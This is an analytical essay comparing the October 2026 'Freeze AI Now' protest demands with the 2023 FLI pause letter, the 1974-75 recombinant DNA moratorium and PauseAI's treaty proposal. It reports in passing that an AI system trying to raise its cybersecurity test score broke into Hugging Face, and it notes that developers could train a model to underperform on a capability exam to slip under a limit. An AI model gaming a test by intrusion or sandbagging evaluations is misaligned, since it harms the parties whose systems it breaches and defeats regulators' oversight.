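# The demands of the October 2026 "Freeze AI Now" protests compared with earlier calls to pause AI

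## What a call to pause AI has to specify

On 20 October 2026 activists rallied in about 50 US cities and college campuses for a freeze on artificial intelligence (AI) development. They wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set guardrails, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). An invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), had described the demand as a pause "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". What would have to happen for such a freeze to end?

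A plan could mean a bill before Congress, a statute in force, or a regulator with staff and a budget, and these may be years apart. It is also unclear who would have to approve it. Earlier campaigns set different terms, which had their own difficulties. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. PauseAI, a campaign that began in Utrecht in May 2023, wants an international pause on the most powerful general AI systems. By October 2023 it was organising protests in seven places in six countries, according to *tomorrow the largest ai safety protest ever*. Irreplaceable, a US nonprofit launched in August 2026 by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions, organised the walkout that October. A halt can apply to one part of "AI development" and not the rest, so it helps to set out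 what the term covers before comparing these demands.

### From training to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or beyond the most capable level of its time, so the systems covered by the term change from year to year. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, they feed it huge amounts of text, code and images. The network predicts what comes next, and after each error the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further by rewarding helpful answers and completed tasks.

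Next, the company's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone make a pathogen or mislead its users. The company then releases the model by offering it through an app, selling access to other businesses, or publishing its parameters for anyone to download, in which case it cannot recall the copies.

If a government forbids only the release of AI models, companies could still train more capable ones and use them in-house. This would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, since that could happen in the laboratory, but it would do a good deal to limit fraud and job losses, which mostly come from wide use. A halt to training would have roughly the opposite effect. Companies would build no stronger systems, but existing ones would stay in use and continue to do whatever harm they already do. A halt to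 testing would be counterproductive under almost any theory of the danger, because tests are one of the few ways to learn whether it is safe to start again.

In practice the steps overlap. Developers test models halfway through training and keep training models that the public already uses. They can also make an old model more capable by giving it better tools. So a call to "stop training" has to define what counts as training before anyone can follow it.

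Lawmakers who need such a definition often use a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training, above which a rule applies. For the standard type of language model, engineers estimate that amount by counting six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. The model would fall under the stricter rules of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law would not cover it, because that law's threshold is 10²⁶.

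A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is attractive because a developer can calculate that number before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But training methods improve, so a model below the threshold today may match one that needed several times as much computation a few years ago. During a long pause, a fixed threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable systems unless someone kept lowering it.

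### Six questions

Anyone who calls for a pause either answers the following questions or leaves them to whoever has to carry it out.

1. Who must stop? It could be one company, every company in a country, or every developer in the world. The organisers of the Boston walkout wanted a national freeze, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Taken literally, that leaves developers abroad free to carry on.

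2. What must stop? Training above a compute threshold is one candidate and release is another. A pause can also fall on the buildings. The US senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, argues for a federal moratorium on the construction of new AI data centres, which would squeeze the supply of computing power without forbidding any particular model.

3. When does it start? A halt can begin at once, on a set date, or when some trigger occurs, such as a promise by every rival to stop too. The protesters who appear in ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* wanted a conditional pause of this last sort in March 2026. A company can agree to one and never have to stop.

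4. How long does it last?

5. What ends it? The answer may be a date, a proof of safety, a law or a change in society. Whatever must happen before the halt ends is its lifting condition.

6. Who checks? Verification means the methods by which outsiders establish that a developer or a country is keeping to the pause. They might inspect data centres, track sales of chips or protect employees who report violations.

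A fixed date answers both questions four and five, but the phrase "at least 6 months", which Sanders quotes from the 2023 letter, answers only one of them. It sets a minimum length without settling when anyone may start again.

A fixed-term pause ends on a known date, so companies can plan around it and nobody has to judge whether it succeeded. But it ends even if nobody has done the work campaigners wanted the time for. Developers might also spend the pause buying chips and refining their methods, then make up much of the lost ground in the first weeks after it ends.

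A pause with a lifting condition stays in force until the condition is met, which ties the halt to its purpose but shifts the dispute to how the condition is worded. Sanders would keep the data-centre moratorium until "strong national safeguards" are in place, which leaves open whose standard of "strong" applies. A loose condition lets Congress end the halt with a weak law, while a demanding one may be impossible to meet, turning the pause into a ban that nobody openly proposed. The pause also becomes a ban if the people who must act to meet the condition don't want to, so much depends on who can declare it met and what they stand to gain by waiting.

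A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Governments can still repeal one, but its terms don't specify when they should. One example is the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states renounce the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty still has no inspectorate, which shows that a ban can prohibit an activity completely while specifying almost nothing about who checks compliance.

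The October protesters took the word "freeze" from the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but would have left their existing arsenals in place. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* refers to the million people who filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. A few weeks before the walkout, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) had looked to the same movement for lessons about AI in *Freeze AI!*. A freeze in this sense holds things at their present level. Presumably, existing models would stay in use and the leading company would keep its lead. The word doesn't specify how a freeze ends, so a freeze may have a fixed term, a condition for lifting it, or neither.

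### A finished case: recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

Molecular biologists have been through a research pause from beginning to end. In the early 1970s, researchers in the United States learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They could carry it into bacteria on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. The bacterium most used in laboratories, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that most of the people doing this work were biochemists, who had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists did. At meetings in 1973, scientists began to discuss what might go wrong.

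The biochemist Paul Berg assembled a committee under the US National Academy of Sciences, with James Watson and David Baltimore among its first members. On 26 July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, and also in *Nature* and the academy's *Proceedings*. The pause it requested was narrow, and the rest of molecular biology carried on. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists two types of experiment that the signatories asked colleagues to put off: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already express, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Researchers could still link other animal DNA to plasmids, but the committee warned that such work should "not be undertaken lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

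The request was voluntary, went to scientists everywhere, and took effect on publication. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the cloning of genes in bacteria the year before, also signed it, although they were among those with the most research to lose from a halt.

The letter gave no end date. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes a moratorium until an international conference could assess the risks. The letter itself set a more demanding condition, that scientists wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or adequate methods had been developed to keep the new molecules from spreading. Organisers can schedule a conference, but an adequate evaluation might never happen, particularly if nobody is allowed to do the experiments.

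According to *Trust in Science*, the central problem of the moratorium was how researchers could study the dangers of a technique without using it. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the conference, described the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". Even research on the risk carried some of that risk, because microbes are hard to handle and multiply quickly once they escape. A demand to stop AI training until developers can prove their systems safe raises a similar problem. Some safety research needs only existing models, but without building a more capable model, it is difficult to establish how one would behave.

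About 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers, physicians and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Three working groups had made preliminary assessments, one on plasmids, one on animal viruses and one on the DNA of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The participants agreed that the design of every experiment should include containment, with its strength matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They then sorted experiments into classes and matched them to four levels of physical containment, from minimal to high. *CRISPR as agent* rates those four levels as the meeting's most significant outcome.

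The halt had lasted seven months, and most of the work could now resume under conditions. Researchers could join animal virus genes to plasmids, for instance, if they worked in a moderate-containment laboratory and used bacteria and plasmids with little ability to grow outside it. The participants kept some experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

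The Asilomar conference still lacked the evaluation of hazards requested in the letter. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the conference's proposals allowed for intuitive estimates of risk at first, with better estimates and revised containment levels as knowledge grew. In effect, the conference satisfied the other half of the letter's condition, a means of preventing spread, and left the hazards to be studied later under containment. That was reasonable for bacteria, because a sealed room and a weakened strain each give some protection if the other fails. A pause on AI that ended on such terms would depend on similar containment, and it is much less certain that anything comparable would hold a very capable AI model.

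It also helped that the scientists who had stopped were largely the ones who decided when to start again. Imperiale and Casadevall contrast Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took agreement among states. When a pause lasts until Congress passes a law, AI developers can lobby for or against that law, but they cannot pass it themselves.

The moratorium left the last of the six questions almost entirely unanswered. No inspector visited laboratories between July 1974 and February 1975. The signatories relied on a small research community whose members knew one another's work and would have had trouble publishing results obtained by breaking the moratorium. Checks became firmer in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to comply because they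 needed the money, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. The companies that train frontier models today are funded mainly by investment and sales, so a government would need some means other than grant conditions to enforce a pause on them.

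## The March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March and published it a week later. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the Asilomar conference as a precedent. The comparison is limited because the biologists who wrote the 1974 request would have to stop their own work. FLI's staff wrote the 2023 letter, after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and addressed it to companies that were racing to build the next model.

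### What the labs would have had to stop

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), calls on "all AI labs" to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The request covers every AI developer in the world, although hardly any of them could have trained such a system. In its FAQ, FLI described those who could as "a very small pool of actors".

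The request covered only the training of frontier models. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4, building products on it and training weaker models. FLI wrote that it wanted only a step back from the race to ever-larger models whose abilities nobody could predict, not "a pause on AI development in general".

There is no standard unit for measuring whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI gave no figure, and would have had difficulty setting one because OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. FLI's policy paper *Policymaking in the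 Pause* (April 2023) relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4 used about eight times as much computation as the next largest model. A rival developer that wanted to comply would have had to rely on the same sort of estimate.

FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It didn't explain who would verify the pause or how. Its reason for wanting everyone included is clearer from the FAQ, where FLI wrote that it believed the companies would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

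If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Only this part of the request could have bound a company against its will, and it contained very little detail. FLI set no deadline for the labs, named no government and did not repeat the six-month figure, so a legislature could have read the request as a call for a moratorium of almost any length.

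To support the pause, FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI wrote, "That point is now."

### Reasons, tasks and conditions

At the centre of the letter, FLI asks whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", whether to develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and whether to risk losing control. It adds that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The case for a pause was therefore partly about work and partly about who gets to decide. However, FLI proposed no vote or public consultation, and it assigned tasks only to the labs, outside experts and policymakers.

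During the pause, AI labs and independent experts were mainly to develop and implement a shared set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that comes from criminal trials. In a footnote, FLI cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That test is less strict. Driving could pass it, because most people accept the risk as reasonable, but driving is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

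"In parallel", AI developers were to work with policymakers on seven things:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
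- well-resourced institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)" that FLI expected from AI

None of these was strictly a condition for resuming training. FLI wrote only that labs "should use this pause" to develop the protocols. It came closest to setting a condition earlier in the letter, when it wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. But that principle applied to all powerful AI, and FLI did not connect it to the end of the pause or explain whose confidence would count.

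FLI later explained the length of the pause in two different ways. Its FAQ of 31 March asks for a pause "for 6 months", without the letter's "at least", which makes the term fixed. Its policy paper of 12 April describes a pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure that systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A fixed term would have let the labs restart that autumn whatever they had done in the meantime, while the April condition might have kept them waiting for years, since nobody knew how to show that a model more capable than GPT-4 met such a standard. The April version fits the letter better, because a minimum length makes little sense unless something else must also happen before the pause ends. But the people who had signed by then had signed the March text, and the FAQ includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect their views.

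On any of these readings, concerns about jobs, propaganda and unelected tech leaders were reasons to pause training but did not affect when it could resume. A company with its protocols in place could have resumed training before the institutions to handle economic disruption had been created.

### Who signed

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. FLI counted over 20,000 signatures by mid-April, 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. The early list was unreliable because someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters or malicious users had added the names of people who never agreed to sign. By 31 March, FLI was vouching only for the names at the top of the list.

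Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and two people who won Nobel Prizes in 2024, the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. But the pause depended on a few companies whose leaders declined to sign, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The heads of AI companies who did sign, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran firms that were not close to training a successor to GPT-4.

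### The April policy paper

*Policymaking in the Pause* was FLI's advice to governments on how to use the six months. It contains seven recommendations, which FLI put forward "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". The most important for a pause is the second, on computing power. FLI wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of it only after a developer had completed a comprehensive risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres, require chip suppliers and cloud companies to check who their customers were, and regulate the supply chain so that software built into the chips could alert a regulator to an unauthorised training run. These measures would have provided some way to make a pause "verifiable", but they would have taken much longer than six months to set up because the chips already in data centres had no such software.

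FLI also recommended that independent auditors certify powerful models before release. National agencies would set the threshold for oversight and have enforcement powers. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Governments would require watermarks in the models themselves to help trace leaks, such as that of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, and would fund standards for telling synthetic content from real. FLI cited an estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety research, compared with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. It wanted any national AI laboratories that governments built to devote at least a quarter of their resources to safety.

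The seven recommendations correspond to six of the letter's seven items, because FLI split the one on watermarking and provenance into two. It left out the request for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. FLI still warns in the introduction that AI could destabilise labour markets and concentrate power in "a small number of unelected corporations", but no recommendation deals with lost income or sharing the gains.

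FLI conceded that governments might not finish all this in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations.

### Present harms

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, publicly criticised the letter, partly because they thought it overlooked the power already gathering in a few companies. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. (The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.) She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender welcomed the letter's question about propaganda but regarded the questions after it as hype that helped AI companies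 sell their products.

FLI answered that it cared about both. In its FAQ, it lists discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage as harms that AI of any capacity can cause, and says that work on these harms and work on future systems are "not mutually exclusive".

The critics were right that the letter never mentions discrimination or bias, which FLI took up only in the FAQ and the policy paper. They had a weaker case on jobs and propaganda, since the letter mentions both, although FLI framed them as questions about what society should allow and did not describe harm to anyone in 2023. The more serious problem is that a pause on training systems beyond GPT-4 would not have helped a person whom a biased hiring program had rejected that spring. The governance measures might have helped but, as FLI had said, they did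 not depend on a pause.

### Was six months too short?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, published his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in *TIME* as soon as the letter came out. He did not sign the letter, though Nate Soares, the executive director of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, did. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that more than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn by trial and error, because he expected the first serious failure to kill everyone.

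He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

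These terms make sense only if the danger is close to certain. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter granted that they were consistent for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%. The commenter put it below 20%, believed most AI experts did too, and called the plan "absolutely insane" at those odds.

FLI never claimed that six months would be enough to make superhuman AI safe. The FAQ says that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help channel the political will for it. This is a reasonable case for a first step, but it leaves open what the labs should do when the six-month minimum ends and the work is unfinished.

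### Enforcement and rivals

Hassabis objected that the pause would not hold even for six months. He later told an interviewer that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world, including China, needed to stop, and he asked who would have monitored it. The letter contains no answer to that question. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, gave a partial answer six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said that very few companies make the necessary chips, and that the largest clusters use so much power that observers can detect them from space. He also thought China's government had its own reasons to stop a domestic company from building something that could overthrow it. That may be so, but it concerns what states might do, and the letter's first request was to companies.

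Others suspected the motives behind the letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a limit set at the level of GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while competitors, many with ties to the signatories, improved their own products. FLI's estimate of an eightfold gap in computing power supports the claim that the limit would mainly affect OpenAI, but it also supports FLI's reply that six months is too short for others to catch up. Still, the suspicion was not absurd, since Musk, a signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

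### Would a pause store up a later jump?

Hassabis also argued that a pause might make matters worse. In his example, the world stops AI development for ten years but keeps improving chips and building data centres. When the moratorium ends, a gifted programmer in a parent's garage has a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and nobody can control what happens next.

How big the jump would be depends on what else stops. Suppose that a given sum of money buys twice as much computing power every two years, and that better methods halve the calculation needed for a given result every year. (Both rates are only for illustration.) Over a pause of *t* years, what a developer can do with the same budget grows by a factor of

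2^(t/2) × 2^t = 2^(1.5t)

After ten years the factor is about 33,000. GPT-4 took thousands of chips running for months, so on these assumptions the programmer in the garage is at least conceivable. If research on methods had also stopped, the factor would be only 32, and the programmer would fall far short. After six months, with both kinds of progress continuing, the factor is about 1.7.

So the objection is strong against a long pause that covers only training, but fairly weak against the one FLI requested. It would become stronger if "at least six months" became several years, because the letter expressly allowed other AI research to continue. A regulator could soften the jump by raising the limit in steps when the pause ends, and the jump may also be smaller if companies buy fewer chips because they cannot use them for larger models. The FAQ does not address this objection, but FLI's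 plan to make access to computing power depend on a risk assessment would still have applied when training resumed.

### What followed

No lab paused in response. In April 2023 Altman said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". This was a statement about the company's schedule rather than a commitment to comply, and outsiders had no way to check it. It also covered only GPT-5, whereas the letter covered any model stronger than GPT-4.

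At the end of May, after the leaders of the main labs had signed a short statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The title implies that the request had a fixed term, although the pause had never begun.

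The eight prominent signatories whose statements FLI printed that month wanted regulation but disagreed about the progress towards it, and none asked for another six months. Bengio saw "great openness to dialogue" among governments. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw talk and photo opportunities, and pointed out that no new laws had passed. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. FLI's own proposals now included requiring developers to prove that powerful systems were safe, secure and ethical before they could get a licence to deploy them.

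Tegmark told Albergotti, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was overwhelmed by how well the letter had done this. He now wanted an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. AI companies that could not yet meet the safety standard would have to wait, which would pause the riskiest work without anyone having to declare a pause. If Tegmark's colleagues shared his expectations, that may explain why the letter was so vague about when the pause would end.

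A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger systems. He thought governments had done more, citing President Biden's order that developers share safety test results, a declaration signed by 28 countries at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act. It is hard to establish how much of this the letter caused, since the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021. Aguirre concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside" and now put lawmakers first, whereas the letter had treated governments as a fallback.

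The letter remained the work people associated with FLI, and it was the first project the podcast host Filan (2025) named when introducing an interview with Aguirre. By the end of that year, FLI had moved on to a statement against superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, this statement did specify what would have to happen before its proposed ban could end.

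By 2026 some of those who had refused to sign were making similar arguments. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) criticised this position for relying on the idea that self-improving AI could escape human control. In a post on X that month, Marcus (2026) wrote that pausing "is a choice" and that the labs continued to refuse it.

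OpenAI paused some training that summer after an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman backed him, as did Musk, the only one of the three who had signed the 2023 letter, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This was much less than the halt FLI had requested, and Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast".

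## PauseAI's demands since May 2023

No lab had paused by May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a Dutch software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had worried about AI since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and thought that research on controlling AI systems was falling behind research on making them more capable. PauseAI began as a chat server, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that month. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that by mid-2026 the group had chapters in more than 15 countries and had run on less than $600,000 in total. Fournes is now PauseAI's chief executive.

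On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, though all three had declined to sign FLI's letter in March. The statement asks for no particular measure, which presumably made it easier to sign. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI takes the signatures as a sign that the companies know the risk is serious. It rejects the suspicion that the companies invented the danger to promote their products, because scientists and activists had raised it years earlier.

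PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, is separate from PauseAI and has its own leadership. It says its protests call for a pause on frontier training "in line with the PauseAI proposal", so the two groups make the same demand. Their expectations differ slightly, as PauseAI US wants a treaty but thinks most of its own influence will come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible.

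### The treaty and its agency

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal several times. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", wording it still used in 2026. The pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI (2026) proposes a treaty that would set up an international AI Safety Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The agency would approve large training runs before they began, approve the release of models after testing them, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. These powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which leaves reactor licensing to national regulators.

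In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) still wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign the treaty. Four months later it concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to block, and it asked for a new process that no single country could veto. It also called the involvement of both the United States and China crucial. These two positions seem hard to reconcile, because a country whose participation is crucial can block the treaty by staying away.

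PauseAI has also been ambivalent about countries acting alone. Both versions call for a pause "right now" by individual countries, especially the United States, or even by California alone. But PauseAI adds that nobody can expect a country to pause for long while others continue. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes were describing the demand as "a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites PauseAI's plan alongside one for a global cap on computing power and another for certifying each country's AI rules.

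### Which systems it would stop

Under the 2025 terms, developers could not train a general AI system unless they could guarantee its safety, if any one of these were true:

- it had more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters
- its training took more than 10²⁵ operations
- they expected it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models that covers 57 subjects

The limit on operations is the same as the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk". A trillion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of text, because 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁵. Developers of large models usually train on several times that much text, so the limit on parameters would cover very few models that the limit on operations did not.

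The exam score replaced an older phrase. In 2024 PauseAI wanted to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the wording used in FLI's letter and in an early draft of PauseAI's FAQ. GPT-4 had scored about 86% on the MMLU exam, so the new wording made the limit measurable without moving it much. By the end of 2024, several companies had published models that matched or beat that score and that anyone could download. A treaty on these terms would be stricter than holding AI at its present level, because people could keep using those models but developers couldn't train new ones of the same quality.

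An exam is also easy to get around, since the limit depends on the score developers expect, and they could train a capable model to do badly. PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce. It keeps the cap anyway, because better training methods could produce a dangerous model that is still below the other two limits.

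PauseAI reassures readers of its FAQ that almost all existing AI and most future models would be legal. But its 2025 proposal would also require the agency's approval for new training runs above a much lower size limit, with a suggested value of a billion parameters. That is a thousandth of the first limit, and phones can run larger models. Many ordinary models would therefore need a permit. PauseAI does not want to restrict narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, and it expects most of them to be too small for the rules to affect.

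Under PauseAI's proposal, an agency would approve a model for release only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Independent experts would look for these by attacking the model, although the group warns against relying on such tests alone. PauseAI's examples of dangerous capabilities are manipulating people, planning strategically and writing code. If the agency counted any ability to write code as dangerous, it would have to refuse nearly every general-purpose model on the market in 2026.

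### What would end the pause

PauseAI explicitly rejects FLI's proposed pause of "at least 6 months" and calls for one of "indeterminate length". It wants the pause lifted only when both a technical condition and a democratic condition are met.

PauseAI words the technical half of the condition in several ways. The opening line of its proposal requires that people know how to build the systems safely, and a later passage requires that developers be able to guarantee that the systems are safe. The FAQ requires the systems to be "provably safe", and the article on how a pause might go wrong requires "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely".

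Proof of safety and expert consensus on safety are different tests. Engineers know how to build safe aircraft, and regulators broadly agree that they do, but nobody has proved that a given airliner will never crash. A mathematical proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do, and no one has managed to express "does no serious harm to people" in that form. A consensus is easier to reach, but the experts may be wrong. If PauseAI means a proof, the pause could last for generations, whereas a pause that requires only a consensus might end within a few years of a good research result.

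Under the 2025 proposal, a company that thought it had a safe design for a model above the limits would apply to the agency. Training could start only if the agency accepted the company's guarantee. Inspectors would oversee the training run, and the agency would test the finished model before allowing its release. Under the 2026 version, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could also veto the release of a superhuman system, even one that everyone agreed was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it.

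Much of this is still vague. The 2025 proposal gives the agency power over individual training runs but does not specify who could declare that the broad consensus exists. The size of the coalition that could use the veto also matters, because if five small countries were enough, a trade dispute might keep a useful system off the market for years.

The veto is PauseAI's clearest explanation of "democratic control". PauseAI includes this half of the condition because it considers a superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". On this view, a company that passed every safety test could still have no right to switch the system on. But the veto belongs to governments, including undemocratic ones, and gives citizens no vote of their own. Elmore is fairly open about this. She imagines oversight by the democratic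 powers, with diplomacy towards the others, and thinks that even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent the world's people better than the present race does. Such a treaty does seem more representative than a handful of companies, though only in a weak sense "democratic".

### Extinction, jobs and power

PauseAI's main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Da Rui and Fournes write that their ultimate goal is to prevent catastrophe. They call the pause "an instrument" and say they would back a better one if it came along. They chose to campaign for a pause because a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand".

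PauseAI does not think that existing models could kill everyone, and it doubts that most of the next ones could. It argues that if companies keep building more powerful systems, one of them eventually will be able to, and nobody knows which. It borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were the earliest one possible.

PauseAI cites researchers' estimates of the chance that AI leads to a very bad outcome, such as extinction. AI safety researchers' estimates range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median is 5%. PauseAI then asks whether the reader would board a plane whose engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%. This comparison uses the mean, although half of those researchers answered 5% or less. Most people would refuse to board at 5% too, so the argument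 still holds. But the analogy leaves out the benefits that a pause would delay, such as new medical treatments. PauseAI acknowledges these losses elsewhere and judges the danger large enough to outweigh them.

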